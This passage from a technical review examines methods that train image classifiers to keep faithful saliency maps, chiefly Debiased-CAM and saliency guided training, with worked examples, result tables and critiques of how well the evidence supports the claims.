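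A small example shows what the map loss adds. Suppose the last convolutional layer has two filters and a 2 by 2 grid. One filter responds to the fish, with an activation of 4 in the top left cell, and the other responds to the man, with an activation of 4 in the bottom left cell. The class score is the sum of the filters' average activations, weighted 0.2 for the fish filter and 0.6 for the man filter. Both averages are 1, so the score is 0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose Grad-CAM uses this score instead of the probability. The student's map then has 0.2 on the fish and 0.6 on the man. The reference map has 0.8 on the fish and nothing elsewhere.

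| Cell | Reference map | Student's map | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (fish) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left (man) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map loss is 0.72 / 4 = 0.18. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, "Fish" gets 0.69 and the classification loss is 0.37. Suppose also that the blur is 0.5 of the maximum and the student estimates it as 0.7, so the level loss is 0.04. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.37 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.57.

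A training step on the classification loss alone would raise both weights by the same amount, because the two filters have the same average activation. The map loss has a slope of −0.3 for the fish weight and +0.3 for the man weight, so a step of size 1 on it would change the fish weight to 0.5 and the man weight to 0.3. The score would still be 0.8, but the map loss would fall to 0.045. In this example, the network can correct the map only by changing what the prediction depends on.

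Ordinary fine-tuning on blurred images uses only the classification loss, which is the same for weights of 0.2 and 0.6 as for weights of 0.8 and 0. The rest of the training data determines which pair the network learns, and blur may lead it to rely more on the man, because blur destroys fins and scales before it destroys the outline of a person. Zhang and colleagues explain the drift of saliency maps in their networks fine-tuned without an explanation loss in essentially this way.

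The squared difference depends on a map's overall brightness as well as its shape. A student's map with 0.4 on the fish and zeros elsewhere has the right shape, but its map loss is 0.04. This could matter because Zhang and colleagues differentiate the class probability, and the derivatives of a probability shrink as it approaches 1. Their equations for the map don't rescale it. Part of the map loss could therefore come from a difference in the two networks' confidence rather than in the regions their maps highlight. For evaluation they use clean-map agreement, which is a correlation and so isn't affected by overall brightness. They also considered correlation as a training loss, but say it takes a lot of computation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues train with cosine similarity, which isn't affected by overall brightness either.

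### The four variants

Zhang and colleagues built four versions of the student to test which parts of the design matter. The versions differ in how they handle the map loss and in whether they train on images with one level of corruption or many.

| Variant | Map loss | Corruption in training | Estimates the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task, single-level | Added to the classification loss | One fixed level | No |
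| Single-task, multi-level | Added to the classification loss | Random level for each image | Yes |
| Multi-task, single-level | Applied to a separate map output | One fixed level | No |
| Multi-task, multi-level | Applied to a separate map output | Random level for each image | Yes |

A single-level student suits a camera that always blurs by the same amount. If the blur varies, the user would need several students and would have to know which one to use. The multi-level student avoids this because it is trained on images that are each blurred at a random level between zero and the maximum, and it learns to estimate that level from the image. Zhang and colleagues used one corrupted copy of each image to keep the datasets the same size, though they note that several copies would probably train a more accurate network.

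They say that learning to estimate the level also improved the labels and maps, because the three tasks are related. The four variants can't establish this. Only the two multi-level students estimate the level, so any difference between them and the single-level students could instead come from their more varied training images. Testing the claim would require a student trained with the map loss on varied levels but without the level loss.

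The comparison between single-task and multi-task training is harder to interpret. In the single-task variants, the program computes the map loss as a number and adds it to the classification loss, but according to the 2020 version, its derivative with respect to the network's weights is zero. If so, the map loss has no effect on gradient descent, and a single-task, single-level student should be equivalent to a network fine-tuned at the same level. But Zhang and colleagues report that the student did somewhat better. Either some error signal from the map loss reached the weights, or the improvement had another source.

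Grad-CAM maps can be trained without a separate output. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues add a Grad-CAM loss to their distillation loss and differentiate the sum, as Ross and colleagues had done with input gradients. The multi-task design is one way to ensure that the error from the map is backpropagated.

### What the method needs

The first requirement is a clean and a corrupted version of every training image, aligned so that each cell of the saliency map covers the same part of the scene in both. This is easy with synthetic corruption. Zhang and colleagues blur images with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. To change the colour temperature, they multiply each pixel's red, green and blue values by fixed factors. They shift it by up to 5,400 kelvin in either direction from 6,600 kelvin, the colour of overcast daylight. A shift towards orange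 changes the pixel values more than an equal shift towards blue.

Darkness was more difficult. Zhang and colleagues used photographs that fixed cameras had taken of the same scenes at different times, but these were all either very bright or very dark. They made the intermediate levels by mixing each pair:

mixed image = (1 − ρ) × day image + ρ × night image

At ρ = 0.5, this gives a double exposure, which is not what a camera records at dusk. More generally, the student learns to undo the corruption that researchers know how to produce, which may differ from the corruption in the images it receives in use. If a camera has always been out of focus, there are no sharp originals, so someone would have to blur sharp photographs from another source, and the result might not be close enough to the camera's own blur.

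Deliberate blurring for privacy fits the requirement much better, and Zhang and colleagues designed a version of the procedure for it. The owner of a private collection trains the reference network on the sharp photographs. The student trains only on the blurred copies, their labels and blur levels, and the reference maps. Once trained, it needs only a blurred photograph and a class to explain. Sharing the maps still reveals some private information, since they show roughly where the important objects were.

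Debiased-CAM also requires a reference network whose saliency maps are correct. Zhang and colleagues assume that the clean maps "serve as a good oracle", but the training procedure does not test this assumption.

### When the reference network uses a shortcut

If the reference network diagnoses pneumonia from a marker in the corner of the X-ray, the student learns to highlight the marker too. The training can even undo an improvement. Suppose blur makes the marker hard to read, and a student begins to rely on the lungs instead. On a 2 by 2 grid, with 0.8 on the marker in the reference map and 0.8 on the lungs in the student's map, the map loss is (0.64 + 0.64) / 4 = 0.32. Training would push this student from the lungs back towards the marker, and clean-map agreement would rise.

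Students pick up their teachers' properties, good or bad. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) found that a student becomes less sensitive to colour if its teacher is insensitive to colour. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this directly for saliency maps, using two teachers. The first teacher's maps put 75.7% of their saliency inside the boxes drawn around objects but matched the boxes' shape poorly (an IoU of 21.3%). The second teacher's maps put less saliency inside the boxes (65.0%) but matched their shape much better (an IoU of 49.7%). The researchers trained students on the same photographs that the teacher saw, with and without a loss for matching the teacher's maps.

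| Student's training | Saliency inside the box, first / second teacher | IoU with the box, first / second teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's outputs only | 60.1% / 58.9% | 31.6% / 35.7% |
| Outputs and maps | 71.1% / 60.3% | 24.8% / 45.7% |

Matching the first teacher's maps improved the student where that teacher was strong and made the student worse where the teacher was weak. These experiments used a type of network with built-in explanations instead of Grad-CAM, and neither teacher relied on a planted shortcut. The results still make it likely that a Debiased-CAM student would reproduce a reference map that highlights a hospital marker.

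Repairing the reference network first helps, but it may not be enough if the student's own training images contain the shortcut. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds-100, a set of bird photographs in which every water bird in the training data appears against water and every land bird against land. Their teacher had been trained in an earlier project to rely on the bird. They tested students of four designs on birds with the opposite background. Students that copied only the teacher's outputs were right 20.5–27.5% of the time, and students that also matched its Grad-CAM maps were right 32.2–37.8% of the time. Guessing between the two classes would get 50%, so even the better students mostly followed the background. In related tests, longer training and blending pairs of training images brought students closer to the teacher.

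Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, found an even larger gap between teacher and student. They took networks already trained to distinguish five kinds of wading bird and distilled them into smaller ones. Every training image had a handwritten digit in one corner that indicated the species, while the digits in the test images were random. The teachers ignored the digits and scored at least 97%. Across three pairs of networks, students that copied only the outputs scored between 24.0% and 45.6%, where chance was 20%. Heatmaps made by covering one patch at a time showed that these students relied mainly on the digit's corner.

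Matching attention maps hardly helped, with scores between 24.3% and 52.0%. Those maps show where a layer is active, not which regions support a class, so they are a weaker guide than Grad-CAM maps. A method that matches the task-relevant part of the teacher's internal activations did much better, scoring 58.3% to 86.4%. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) similarly found that, for both text and image classifiers, distillation on the whole weakens the resistance to spurious cues that a teacher has acquired.

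Zhang and colleagues recognized that the method depends on the quality of the reference maps. They write that human labellers should verify the clean maps, and they chose images for their user studies whose clean maps represented the label well, because "debiasing towards untruthful CAMs is futile". If the clean maps highlight a shortcut, the training could even be harmful, since it would teach the student to use that shortcut.

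Checking a map takes less work than drawing one, so the method would still save labour. But a person checking maps judges whether they look plausible, and will miss a shortcut that is where the evidence should be, such as a chest drain over a collapsed lung. Discarding a bad map would not solve the problem either, because it would leave that image with only the classification loss, which the student can satisfy by using the shortcut.

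## What Debiased-CAM did to accuracy, maps and human judgement

Zhang and colleagues tested Debiased-CAM in five experiments, each with a different combination of dataset, task and corruption.

| Dataset | Images | Task | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 13,395 | Name the object (10 classes) | Blur |
| NTCIR-12 | 44,902 | Name the wearer's activity from a body-worn camera (21 classes) | Blur |
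| COCO | 123,287 | Write a caption | Blur |
| NTCIR-12 | 44,902 | Name the wearer's activity | Colour temperature |
| Transient Attributes | 4,584 | Say which of four outdoor conditions apply | Day to night |

The experiments compared the original network, trained only on clean images, with Debiased-CAM students and with networks fine-tuned on the same kind of corrupted images without the map loss. Below, "student" means a version with a separate map output unless noted otherwise.

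The task score for classification is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct labels that the classifier assigns. The task score for captioning is BLEU-4, which compares short sequences of words in the generated captions with those in captions that people wrote.

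The score for the maps is clean-map agreement, which is a Pearson correlation:

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̄)² )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the saliency of pixel i in the map being scored and in the clean reference map, and ā and b̄ are the maps' averages. In the 2 by 2 grid from the previous section, the fish is in the top left cell and the man is in the bottom left. The reference map has 0.8 on the fish and zeros elsewhere. A map with 0.2 on the fish and 0.6 on the man has a correlation of 0 with the reference. The training step that moved these values to 0.5 and 0.3 raises the correlation to 0.82. A map with everything on the man gets −0.33, and a map with 0.4 on the fish and nothing elsewhere gets 1, because overall brightness doesn't affect the correlation.

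### Blurred photographs

Zhang and colleagues blurred the images at several strengths. The strongest was a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 32, applied to images scaled to at most 1,000 pixels a side. The 2020 version of their paper reports results as percentage changes from the original network's score on the same blurred images. The table below gives the changes in task score and clean-map agreement at the strongest blur.

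| Network | ImageNette | NTCIR-12 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, one blur level | +21% / +21% | +22% / +15% | −6% / +113% |
| Student, one blur level | +49% / +71% | +267% / +229% | +5% / +224% |
| Fine-tuned, many levels | +29% / +20% | +140% / +44% | +38% / +124% |
| Student, many levels | +45% / +63% | +302% / +181% | +41% / +207% |

The students beat the matching fine-tuned networks on both scores in all three experiments. Zhang and colleagues write that the single-level student's improvements on ImageNette were up to 2.33 times the fine-tuned network's for the task and up to 6.03 times for the maps. These ratios compare improvements, not scores. The first is 49% divided by 21%. The second fits the figures for the next-strongest blur, where clean-map agreement rose by 42% for the student and 7% for the fine-tuned network. At those blur levels, the student's task score was about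 23% higher than the fine-tuned network's, and its clean-map agreement was about 33% higher.

The large percentage improvements for NTCIR-12 partly reflect how badly the original network did. Neither score can exceed 1, so a 302% improvement means the original network's task score was at most 0.25 under the strongest blur, and a 229% improvement means its clean-map agreement was at most 0.30. By the same reasoning, its task score on blurred ImageNette photographs was at most 0.67, compared with a perfect score on the unblurred ones, which come from the larger collection it was first trained on.

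NTCIR-12 is the more realistic test because body-worn cameras often move and blur their pictures, and their owners may want the pictures blurred to protect bystanders. Zhang and colleagues repeated this experiment with three other convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and Xception), and the students again improved on both scores.

Captioning went less well. All the networks wrote poor captions from blurred images, and clean-map agreement was low even for the original network at a standard deviation of 1, a blur that would be hard to see in a picture 1,000 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues suggest that captioning is harder and that the error signal from the map fades as it passes back through the sentence-writing part of the network. But a map that changes this much under a barely visible blur may already be unstable, which would make it a poor training target. The map loss also did little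 to improve the captions. Among the networks trained on many blur levels, the student's BLEU-4 score rose by 41% and the fine-tuned network's by 38%, so nearly all of the gain came from training on varied images.

### Colour and daylight

The colour experiment gives the clearest evidence that accuracy and map faithfulness don't always change together. This table shows the changes for networks trained at a single colour shift, again relative to the original network on the same images. Negative shifts make the image more orange and positive shifts make it bluer.

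| Shift in kelvin | Fine-tuned: task / agreement | Student: task / agreement |
|---|---|---|
| −5,400 | +2% / −8% | +10% / +16% |
| −3,600 | −1% / −10% | +6% / +6% |
| −1,800 | 0% / −13% | +5% / −1% |
| +1,800 | −1% / −13% | +4% / −2% |
| +3,600 | −1% / −13% | +5% / −1% |
| +5,400 | 0% / −12% | +4% / +1% |

Fine-tuning did not change task accuracy, but it lowered agreement with the clean maps at every shift, so accuracy alone would have made the retraining look harmless. Zhang and colleagues think the recoloured images were too similar to the originals to teach the classifier anything new. If so, no particular change to the network would have reduced the classification loss much, and nothing in that loss prevented the maps from changing.

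They also write that the students improved both scores compared with the original network. The table supports this for the task score, but for the maps it does so only at the two larger orange shifts. Elsewhere the student's agreement was within 2% of the original network's. Colour shifts did much less damage than blur, so there was less to recover. In these cases the map loss mainly prevented the harm that fine-tuning would have done.

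In the lighting experiment, the networks classified outdoor scenes as snowy, sunny, foggy, or at dawn or dusk, while Zhang and colleagues faded each daytime photograph into a night-time one of the same place. As with blur, they report that all maps drifted as the pictures got darker, and that the students' maps drifted least. But lighting is an awkward test of the method because darkness, unlike blur, is evidence about the correct label, such as whether a scene is sunny or at dusk. A network may therefore be right to use different parts of the picture as it darkens, but measuring agreement with the clean map would still count that change as an error.

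Pilot tests covered other corruptions. Snow, fog and frost changed the maps moderately, random noise and JPEG compression had small effects, and changes in brightness or contrast had almost none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may be unnecessary for some corruptions.

### Whether accuracy paid for the maps

Zhang and colleagues argue that their training made the model both more explainable and more accurate, because the clean maps directed the student to the relevant pixels. People often assume that making a model more explainable reduces its accuracy.

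The claim mostly holds on corrupted images. The fairest check compares a student with a fine-tuned network trained on the same single level of corruption, since the map loss is the main difference between them. On ImageNette at the strongest blur, the task score improved by 21% with fine-tuning alone and by 49% with the map loss added. On NTCIR-12, the improvements were 22% and 267%. The largest exception in the 2020 table is captioning at the slightest blur, where the fine-tuned network improved by 15% and the student by 9%.

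Results on clean images were more mixed. The student trained on many blur levels scored 4% below the original network on unblurred NTCIR-12 images, and 19% below it on captions for nearly sharp COCO images. These drops seem to come from training one network to handle everything from sharp to very blurred images. The map loss is probably not the cause, because the fine-tuned networks trained on many levels dropped slightly more (10% and 20%). With colour shifts, the student trained on many levels scored 4% higher than the original even on unshifted images.

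Zhang and colleagues found that each single-level student did best at the blur level it was trained on and worse than the multi-level student at other levels. The multi-level student therefore seems the better choice for a camera whose blur varies, even though it does slightly worse at each level than the student trained for that level.

The single-task students' results are puzzling, because the map loss should not help them if, as the 2020 version says, it gives them no gradient. At the strongest blur on ImageNette, the single-level version of this student had a slightly smaller gain in task score than the fine-tuned network (19% against 21%), as expected. Yet its clean-map agreement rose by 42%, against 21% for the fine-tuned network. On NTCIR-12 the gap was wider, at 65% against 15%. If these gaps come from chance differences between training runs, other gaps of this size could too. Agreement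 rose even more for the students with a separate map output (71% on ImageNette and 229% on NTCIR-12), so the benefit of a trainable map is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The comparisons also don't show whether the maps themselves improved accuracy. The student gets information from a network that saw the sharp image, and any such information might help. None of the variants tried the obvious alternative of copying the original network's output probabilities, as in ordinary knowledge distillation.

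### What people did with the maps

In two studies, Zhang and colleagues then asked online workers to imagine a smart camera that blurs its pictures for privacy, labels them, and displays a heatmap. Both studies used ten ImageNette photographs, one per class, with no blur, weak blur (a standard deviation of 16) or strong blur (32). The heatmap came from the original network given the sharp photograph, the original network given the blurred one, or the multi-level student given the blurred one.

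In the first study, 32 people each saw all ten photographs. For each photograph, they first marked on the sharp version which cells of a 5 by 5 grid mattered most for the label. They then saw the blurred version with all three maps side by side, unnamed and in random order, and rated how well each map represented the label. On blurred images, the clean maps averaged 7.83 out of 10. Depending on the blur, the student's maps averaged between 6.00 and 7.21, and the drifted maps, which the original network produced for the blurred images, averaged between 3.05 and 4.98. The student's maps matched the marked cells 69.4–79.0% as well as the clean maps did, while the drifted maps matched them 21.3–43.7% as well.

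These are measurements of plausibility, since the participants had no way of knowing what either network had used.

The second study tested whether the maps helped people check a label. The analysis included 155 people, who each judged seven photographs with one map per photograph. They saw the blurred picture, the label and the map, and divided 100% among the possible labels by how likely each seemed. They rated the map before seeing the sharp photograph and again afterwards.

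| Measure | Weak blur: drifted map / student's map | Strong blur: drifted map / student's map |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling error | 18.2% / 9.5% | About 20% for all maps |
| Probability given to the true label | 75.4% / 82.8% | About 69% for all maps |
| How well the map represents the label (out of 10) | 5.6 / 7.7 | 4.4 / 6.4 |
| Helpfulness (−3 to 3) | 0.15 / 1.56 | −0.49 / 0.60 |

At weak blur, people who saw the student's map made about half as many errors. At strong blur they did no better, but still rated the student's map as more helpful. Even the clean map didn't improve their decisions at that level, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pictures were too blurred for any map to be useful. That conclusion is reasonable, and it means that helpfulness ratings can't replace measuring whether a map improves people's decisions.

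The drop in labelling errors at weak blur is less certain than the differences in ratings. The 1,085 trials were spread over nine conditions, or about 120 each, so the drop from 18.2% to 9.5% amounts to roughly ten answers. Because Zhang and colleagues made many comparisons, they set a strict significance threshold of p < 0.001. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the map made no difference.) The differences in ratings between the maps easily met that threshold. The overall effect of map type on labelling errors did not, with a p-value of about 0.04, and it did not vary significantly with the level of blur. The 2020 version, which appears to analyse the same experiment with different exclusions, also reports a drop, from 16.8% to 6.8% among 171 people, but the evidence that errors halved is still only suggestive.

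The choice of photographs also favoured the method. Zhang and colleagues picked images whose drifted maps visibly highlighted the wrong things under strong blur, and whose student maps fell between the drifted and the clean ones. This was sensible, because people can't react to a difference they can't see. But the results apply to cases where the drifted map was clearly wrong, so the average benefit over all blurred photographs would presumably be smaller.

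Nobody labelled the photographs without a map, so we can't tell whether the student's maps helped people, the drifted maps misled them, or both. The maps also always explained the correct label, because the study was not about catching a model's mistakes. If the label on the screen was always correct too, as seems likely, a person who simply accepted it would have scored perfectly.

Some participants did roughly that. One, shown a strongly blurred French horn, wrote "I am flying a bit blind" and accepted the suggested label. Zhang and colleagues call this blind trust, and they also found signs of confirmation bias, in which people judge a map by what they already believe is in the picture. One participant thought a misleading map made a blurred garbage truck clearer, and realised only on seeing the sharp photograph that "it's in the wrong spot". Another complained that a map had "focused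 on the wrong thing" although it was highlighting the dog. People could tell good maps from bad ones fairly well when they could see the sharp photograph, but a person using such a camera would have only the blurred one.

### Agreement with a clean map is not faithfulness

Zhang and colleagues say that Debiased-CAM recovers the "faithfulness" of explanations, although they accept that the drifted maps reflected the baseline networks' reasoning. If a drifted map correctly shows that a network relies on the man, replacing it with a map of the fish is an improvement only if the network now relies on the fish.

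The results on uncorrupted images show that a map's agreement with the original clean map can differ from its faithfulness to the model that produced it. The original network's map of a clean image is the reference, so it scores 1, and percentage changes from it convert directly to absolute scores. In the colour experiment, the network fine-tuned on many shifts scored 0.84 on unshifted pictures, and the matching student scored 0.93. In the NTCIR-12 blur experiment, the corresponding scores on sharp pictures were 0.75 and 0.86. Retraining had changed the networks' weights, so their maps differed from the original's, but each map may have been perfectly faithful to the network it came from.

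If Grad-CAM is reasonably faithful for both networks, high agreement between their maps means that the student relies on roughly the same places in the blurred image as the original did in the sharp one. The higher task scores fit this reading, since purely cosmetic changes to the maps would not have made the classifier more accurate. But the scores could also have risen because the map loss improved the network's features in some more general way. The argument also assumes that Grad-CAM is faithful, which a test of faithfulness should check.

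Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues more accurately describe their aim as improving the "agreeability" of explanations, meaning how well they fit what people already know. Agreement with the clean maps serves that aim well when those maps are sensible.

To test whether the student had changed its evidence, a researcher could paint out either the fish or the man in the sharp original, blur the result, and measure how the prediction changes. Blurring last would avoid leaving a sharp-edged hole in a blurred scene. If the fine-tuned network's probability for "Fish" fell from 0.9 to 0.4 without the man, but only to 0.8 without the fish, its drifted map would have correctly highlighted the man. If the student's probability fell to 0.3 without the fish and stayed at 0.85 without the man, training would have changed what the network uses, and the new map would also be correct. But if the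 student still depended mainly on the man while its map highlighted the fish, the new map would be a worse explanation than the one it replaced.

Zhang and colleagues report no such test. They measured task scores, correlations between maps, and people's judgements, and these measures don't show which of the three outcomes usually occurs.

The evidence also comes from a single team. Zhang and colleagues first posted the paper in December 2020 and last revised it in March 2022, but the versions largely report the same experiments, so they don't confirm one another. A brief search found no independent replication, though one may exist, and no test on newer architectures such as vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. A standard vision transformer has no final convolutional layer, so anyone trying the method there would first have to rebuild the map layers around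 another part of the network.

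## Retraining by masking the pixels with the smallest gradients

Saliency guided training, which Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the network's own input gradients to estimate which pixels don't matter, and trains the network to produce the same output when those pixels are masked. Unlike Debiased-CAM, it doesn't need a clean copy of every training image or a reference network with good saliency maps.

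The method is meant to reduce noise in saliency maps. The input gradient of an ordinary network can change sharply when the image changes slightly, so a saliency map for a photo of a fish may have bright specks all over the water. Ismail and colleagues reason that if the water is irrelevant and the map is faithful, the gradients there should be close to zero. They did not design the method to remove shortcuts, and it could make a network rely on them more.

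Ismail and colleagues' method uses no human-drawn maps, but some researchers also use the name "saliency-guided" for methods that train on them. *Divisive Decisions* (2025), for example, describes a "saliency-guided" loss that compares a network's map with a human one.

### How the training works

For each batch of images, the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to every pixel.
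2. Replace the pixels with the lowest gradients by random values from the normal range of pixel values.
3. Run the network on both the original and the masked image.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss below.

total loss = cross-entropy on the original image + λ × KL( f(x) ‖ f(x̃) )

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the original image and f(x̃) is the list for the masked one. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

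KL( P ‖ Q ) = Σ P(c) × log( P(c) / Q(c) ), summed over the classes c

If the network gives "Fish" 0.9 and "Dog" 0.1 for the original image, but 0.6 and 0.4 for the masked one, the divergence is 0.23. If the two outputs are identical, it is zero. Ismail and colleagues masked half the pixels in their image experiments and set λ to 1.

A linear model shows why this should shrink irrelevant gradients. If a pixel has weight w, replacing its value x with a random value r changes the score by w × (r − x). The score stays constant for every r only if w, which is also the pixel's gradient, is zero. The link is looser in a deep network, because the output can stay nearly constant across large changes to a pixel and still have a steep slope at one particular value.

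The explanation losses described so far include the saliency map. This method uses the map only to choose which pixels to mask, so training needs no second derivatives. But it doesn't check whether pixels with small gradients are irrelevant. If half the pixels in an image matter slightly and the other half matter a lot, the network learns to ignore the pixels that matter slightly.

The definition of a low gradient is also unclear. Ismail and colleagues describe large negative gradients as informative, but their formula sorts gradients from smallest to largest, so read literally, it would mask the most negative ones first. A pixel with a gradient of −3 would be masked before one with a gradient of 0, although the network depends far more on the first pixel. Some later versions of the method rank gradients by absolute value, and others mask negative gradients on purpose.

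### Results on images, text and time series

Ismail and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and photographs of 260 bird species. With saliency guided training, most gradients were close to zero and a few were far from it, and the example maps mostly highlighted the object instead of the background. This confirms that the loss works as intended, but sparse maps aren't necessarily faithful.

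To test faithfulness, the researchers measured the network's accuracy as they painted the most salient pixels in the digits black. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 3,360 with ordinary training and 1,818 with saliency guided training. A network trained normally and then fine-tuned with the new loss scored 2,259. The improvement held for all the gradient-based maps they tried. They ran this test only on MNIST, because ordinary photographs have no equivalent of its black background. Part of the improvement may come from the network rather than the map, since a network that depends on fewer pixels loses accuracy faster when those pixels are removed.

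For text, Ismail and colleagues used two measures from the ERASER benchmark. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the words that the map marks as most important, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after removing all the other words, so lower is better. Suppose a network gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.5 without the marked words and to 0.85 with only those words. Its comprehensiveness is then 0.4 and its sufficiency is 0.05. The benchmark averages each measure over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

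For text, masking instead replaces each low-ranked word with the last high-ranked word before it, which keeps the text the same length. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps on film reviews, claims to check against a source (FEVER), and sentence pairs that may contradict each other (e-SNLI).

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: ordinary / guided / random words | Sufficiency: ordinary / guided / random words |
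|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.200 / 0.240 / 0.056 | 0.042 / 0.013 / 0.294 |
| FEVER | 0.007 / 0.008 / 0.001 | 0.012 / 0.011 / 0.003 |
| e-SNLI | 0.117 / 0.126 / 0.058 | 0.420 / 0.387 / 0.366 |

The gains are clear for film reviews and small elsewhere. On FEVER and e-SNLI, both kinds of network had worse sufficiency scores than a random choice of words. Ismail and colleagues suspect that cutting a text down to a few words disrupts the network's predictions whichever words remain. This explanation is plausible for e-SNLI, where the average text has only 16 words.

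Comprehensiveness is better evidence than sufficiency. Saliency guided training teaches a network to keep its prediction when low-ranked words are removed, which is almost exactly what sufficiency measures, so the guided network has an advantage over an ordinary one on that metric. Neither network is trained to handle the removal of its most important words, so comprehensiveness doesn't give the guided network the same advantage.

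The time-series experiments used ten synthetic datasets, each with 50 measurements at 50 points in time. Ismail and colleagues added a constant to certain cells for one class and subtracted it for the other, so they knew where the information was, but not whether each network used all of it. They measured precision (the fraction of highly scored cells that were informative) and recall (the fraction of informative cells that had high scores), and subtracted the values for a random ranking.

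Results depended on the type of network. In a convolutional network for sequences, the precision of plain gradient maps rose from 0.106 to 0.168 above random, and recall rose from 0.125 to 0.171. In an LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time, precision was worse than random under both kinds of training (−0.113 and −0.119). In transformers, precision fell for five of the six ways of making a map, and recall fell for four. The LSTM did better in a separate experiment, where its maps found informative cells mainly near the end of a sequence after ordinary training, but anywhere in the sequence after saliency guided training.

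*Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025) applies the same loss to medical images, and *AttnGen* (2026) applies it to DNA sequences, using the network's attention scores instead of gradients to choose what to mask.

### Separating correlated features: SaliencyDecor

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) argue in *SaliencyDecor* that masking does not address one cause of noisy saliency maps. The features inside a network are often correlated, so the gradient spreads over several features that carry the same information.

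Suppose two filters respond to a fish's fin and nearly always have the same activation. The network could weight them 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 3 and −2, and its score would hardly change. But if the filters depend on slightly different pixels, the three weightings would produce different saliency maps. The third would show strong positive and negative patches that mostly cancel out.

SaliencyDecor removes these correlations with a transformation called ZCA whitening:

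z̃ = Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ)

Here z is the list of feature values for one image, μ is their average over the batch, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. Suppose the outputs of the two filters have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The first whitened feature is then 1.49 times the first filter's output minus 0.75 times the second's, and the second whitened feature is 1.49 times the second filter's output minus 0.75 times the first's. Both whitened features are 0.75 if both filters output 1, but they are 2.24 and −2.24 if the filters output 1 and −1. Whitening shrinks what the filters have in common and magnifies their differences, and the resulting features are uncorrelated. Karkehabadi and colleagues whiten the features in groups of 64 to save computation.

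They keep the masking step and use a loss with three terms:

total loss = cross-entropy + α × KL( f(x) ‖ f(x̃) ) + λ × ‖ Z̃ᵀZ̃ − I ‖

Z̃ holds the whitened features for the whole batch, and I is the identity matrix. The last term is meant to penalise any remaining correlation. They define Z̃ with one column per image, so the product compares images with one another, though presumably they mean it to compare features. In that case the term would act mainly on correlations between groups, since whitening already removes those within a group. They set α to 0.1 and λ to 0.01 and masked 25% of the pixels.

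To test the maps numerically, they again remove the most salient pixels from MNIST digits. The area under the accuracy curve was 5,353 for ordinary training, 4,459 for saliency guided training and 3,707 for SaliencyDecor. If both axes are percentages, average accuracy during the removal was about 54%, 45% and 37%, respectively.

The evidence for this general claim is narrow. The test covers one dataset of small digits and one two-layer network, and the paper does not report how much the results vary across repeated runs. For colour photographs, the only evidence about the maps is a set of examples that look sharper.

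The comparison with saliency guided training may also be uneven. That method cut the area by 46% in its original experiment but by only 17% here, where SaliencyDecor cut it by 31%. The two papers' numbers aren't directly comparable, since the networks and the removal procedure may differ. But Karkehabadi and colleagues say they kept their settings the same across experiments. If that includes saliency guided training, they ran it with half the masking and a tenth of the weight that Ismail and colleagues used.

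### An illustration with two features

Neither paper tested its method on data with a known shortcut. A hypothetical model with two features illustrates what could go wrong.

Suppose each image has a core feature and a shortcut. In the training data both equal 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The model's score is

score = 1 × core feature + 3 × shortcut

and a logistic function turns it into a probability. The gradients are 1 and 3, so masking half the features hides the core feature. Suppose its random replacement is 1 or −1 with equal chance. For an image of the first class, the score stays at 4 in one case and falls to 2 in the other, and the KL term penalises the change.

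The model can avoid the penalty by dropping the core feature. The table compares the original weights with weights of 0 and 4.

| | Weights 1 and 3 | Weights 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on a training image | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Average KL term | 0.036 | 0 |
| Share of the saliency on the shortcut | 75% | 100% |
| Probability of the true class, shortcut absent | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the true class, shortcut reversed | 0.12 | 0.02 |

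The second model has the lower total loss and the sharper map, but it can no longer classify an image without the shortcut, as the first model could.

Training moves in this direction too. An ordinary training step of size 1 would raise both weights slightly, to 1.02 and 3.02. With the KL term added at λ = 1, the same step lowers the core weight to 0.95 and raises the shortcut's weight to 3.05. With further training, the core weight would settle at about 0.4, where the cross-entropy pushes it up as strongly as the KL term pushes it down, while the shortcut's weight would keep growing.

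Both maps in this example are perfectly faithful, because in a linear model the gradients are the weights. But training made the model worse by pushing it toward the shortcut. The method increases reliance on whichever feature the model already weights more heavily, so if the weights had started at 3 for the core feature and 1 for the shortcut, the same calculation would have pushed the model away from the shortcut.

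Whitening alone would not change this. If no feature is an exact combination of the others, a linear layer can compute the same scores from the whitened features as from the originals, so it can still use the shortcut.

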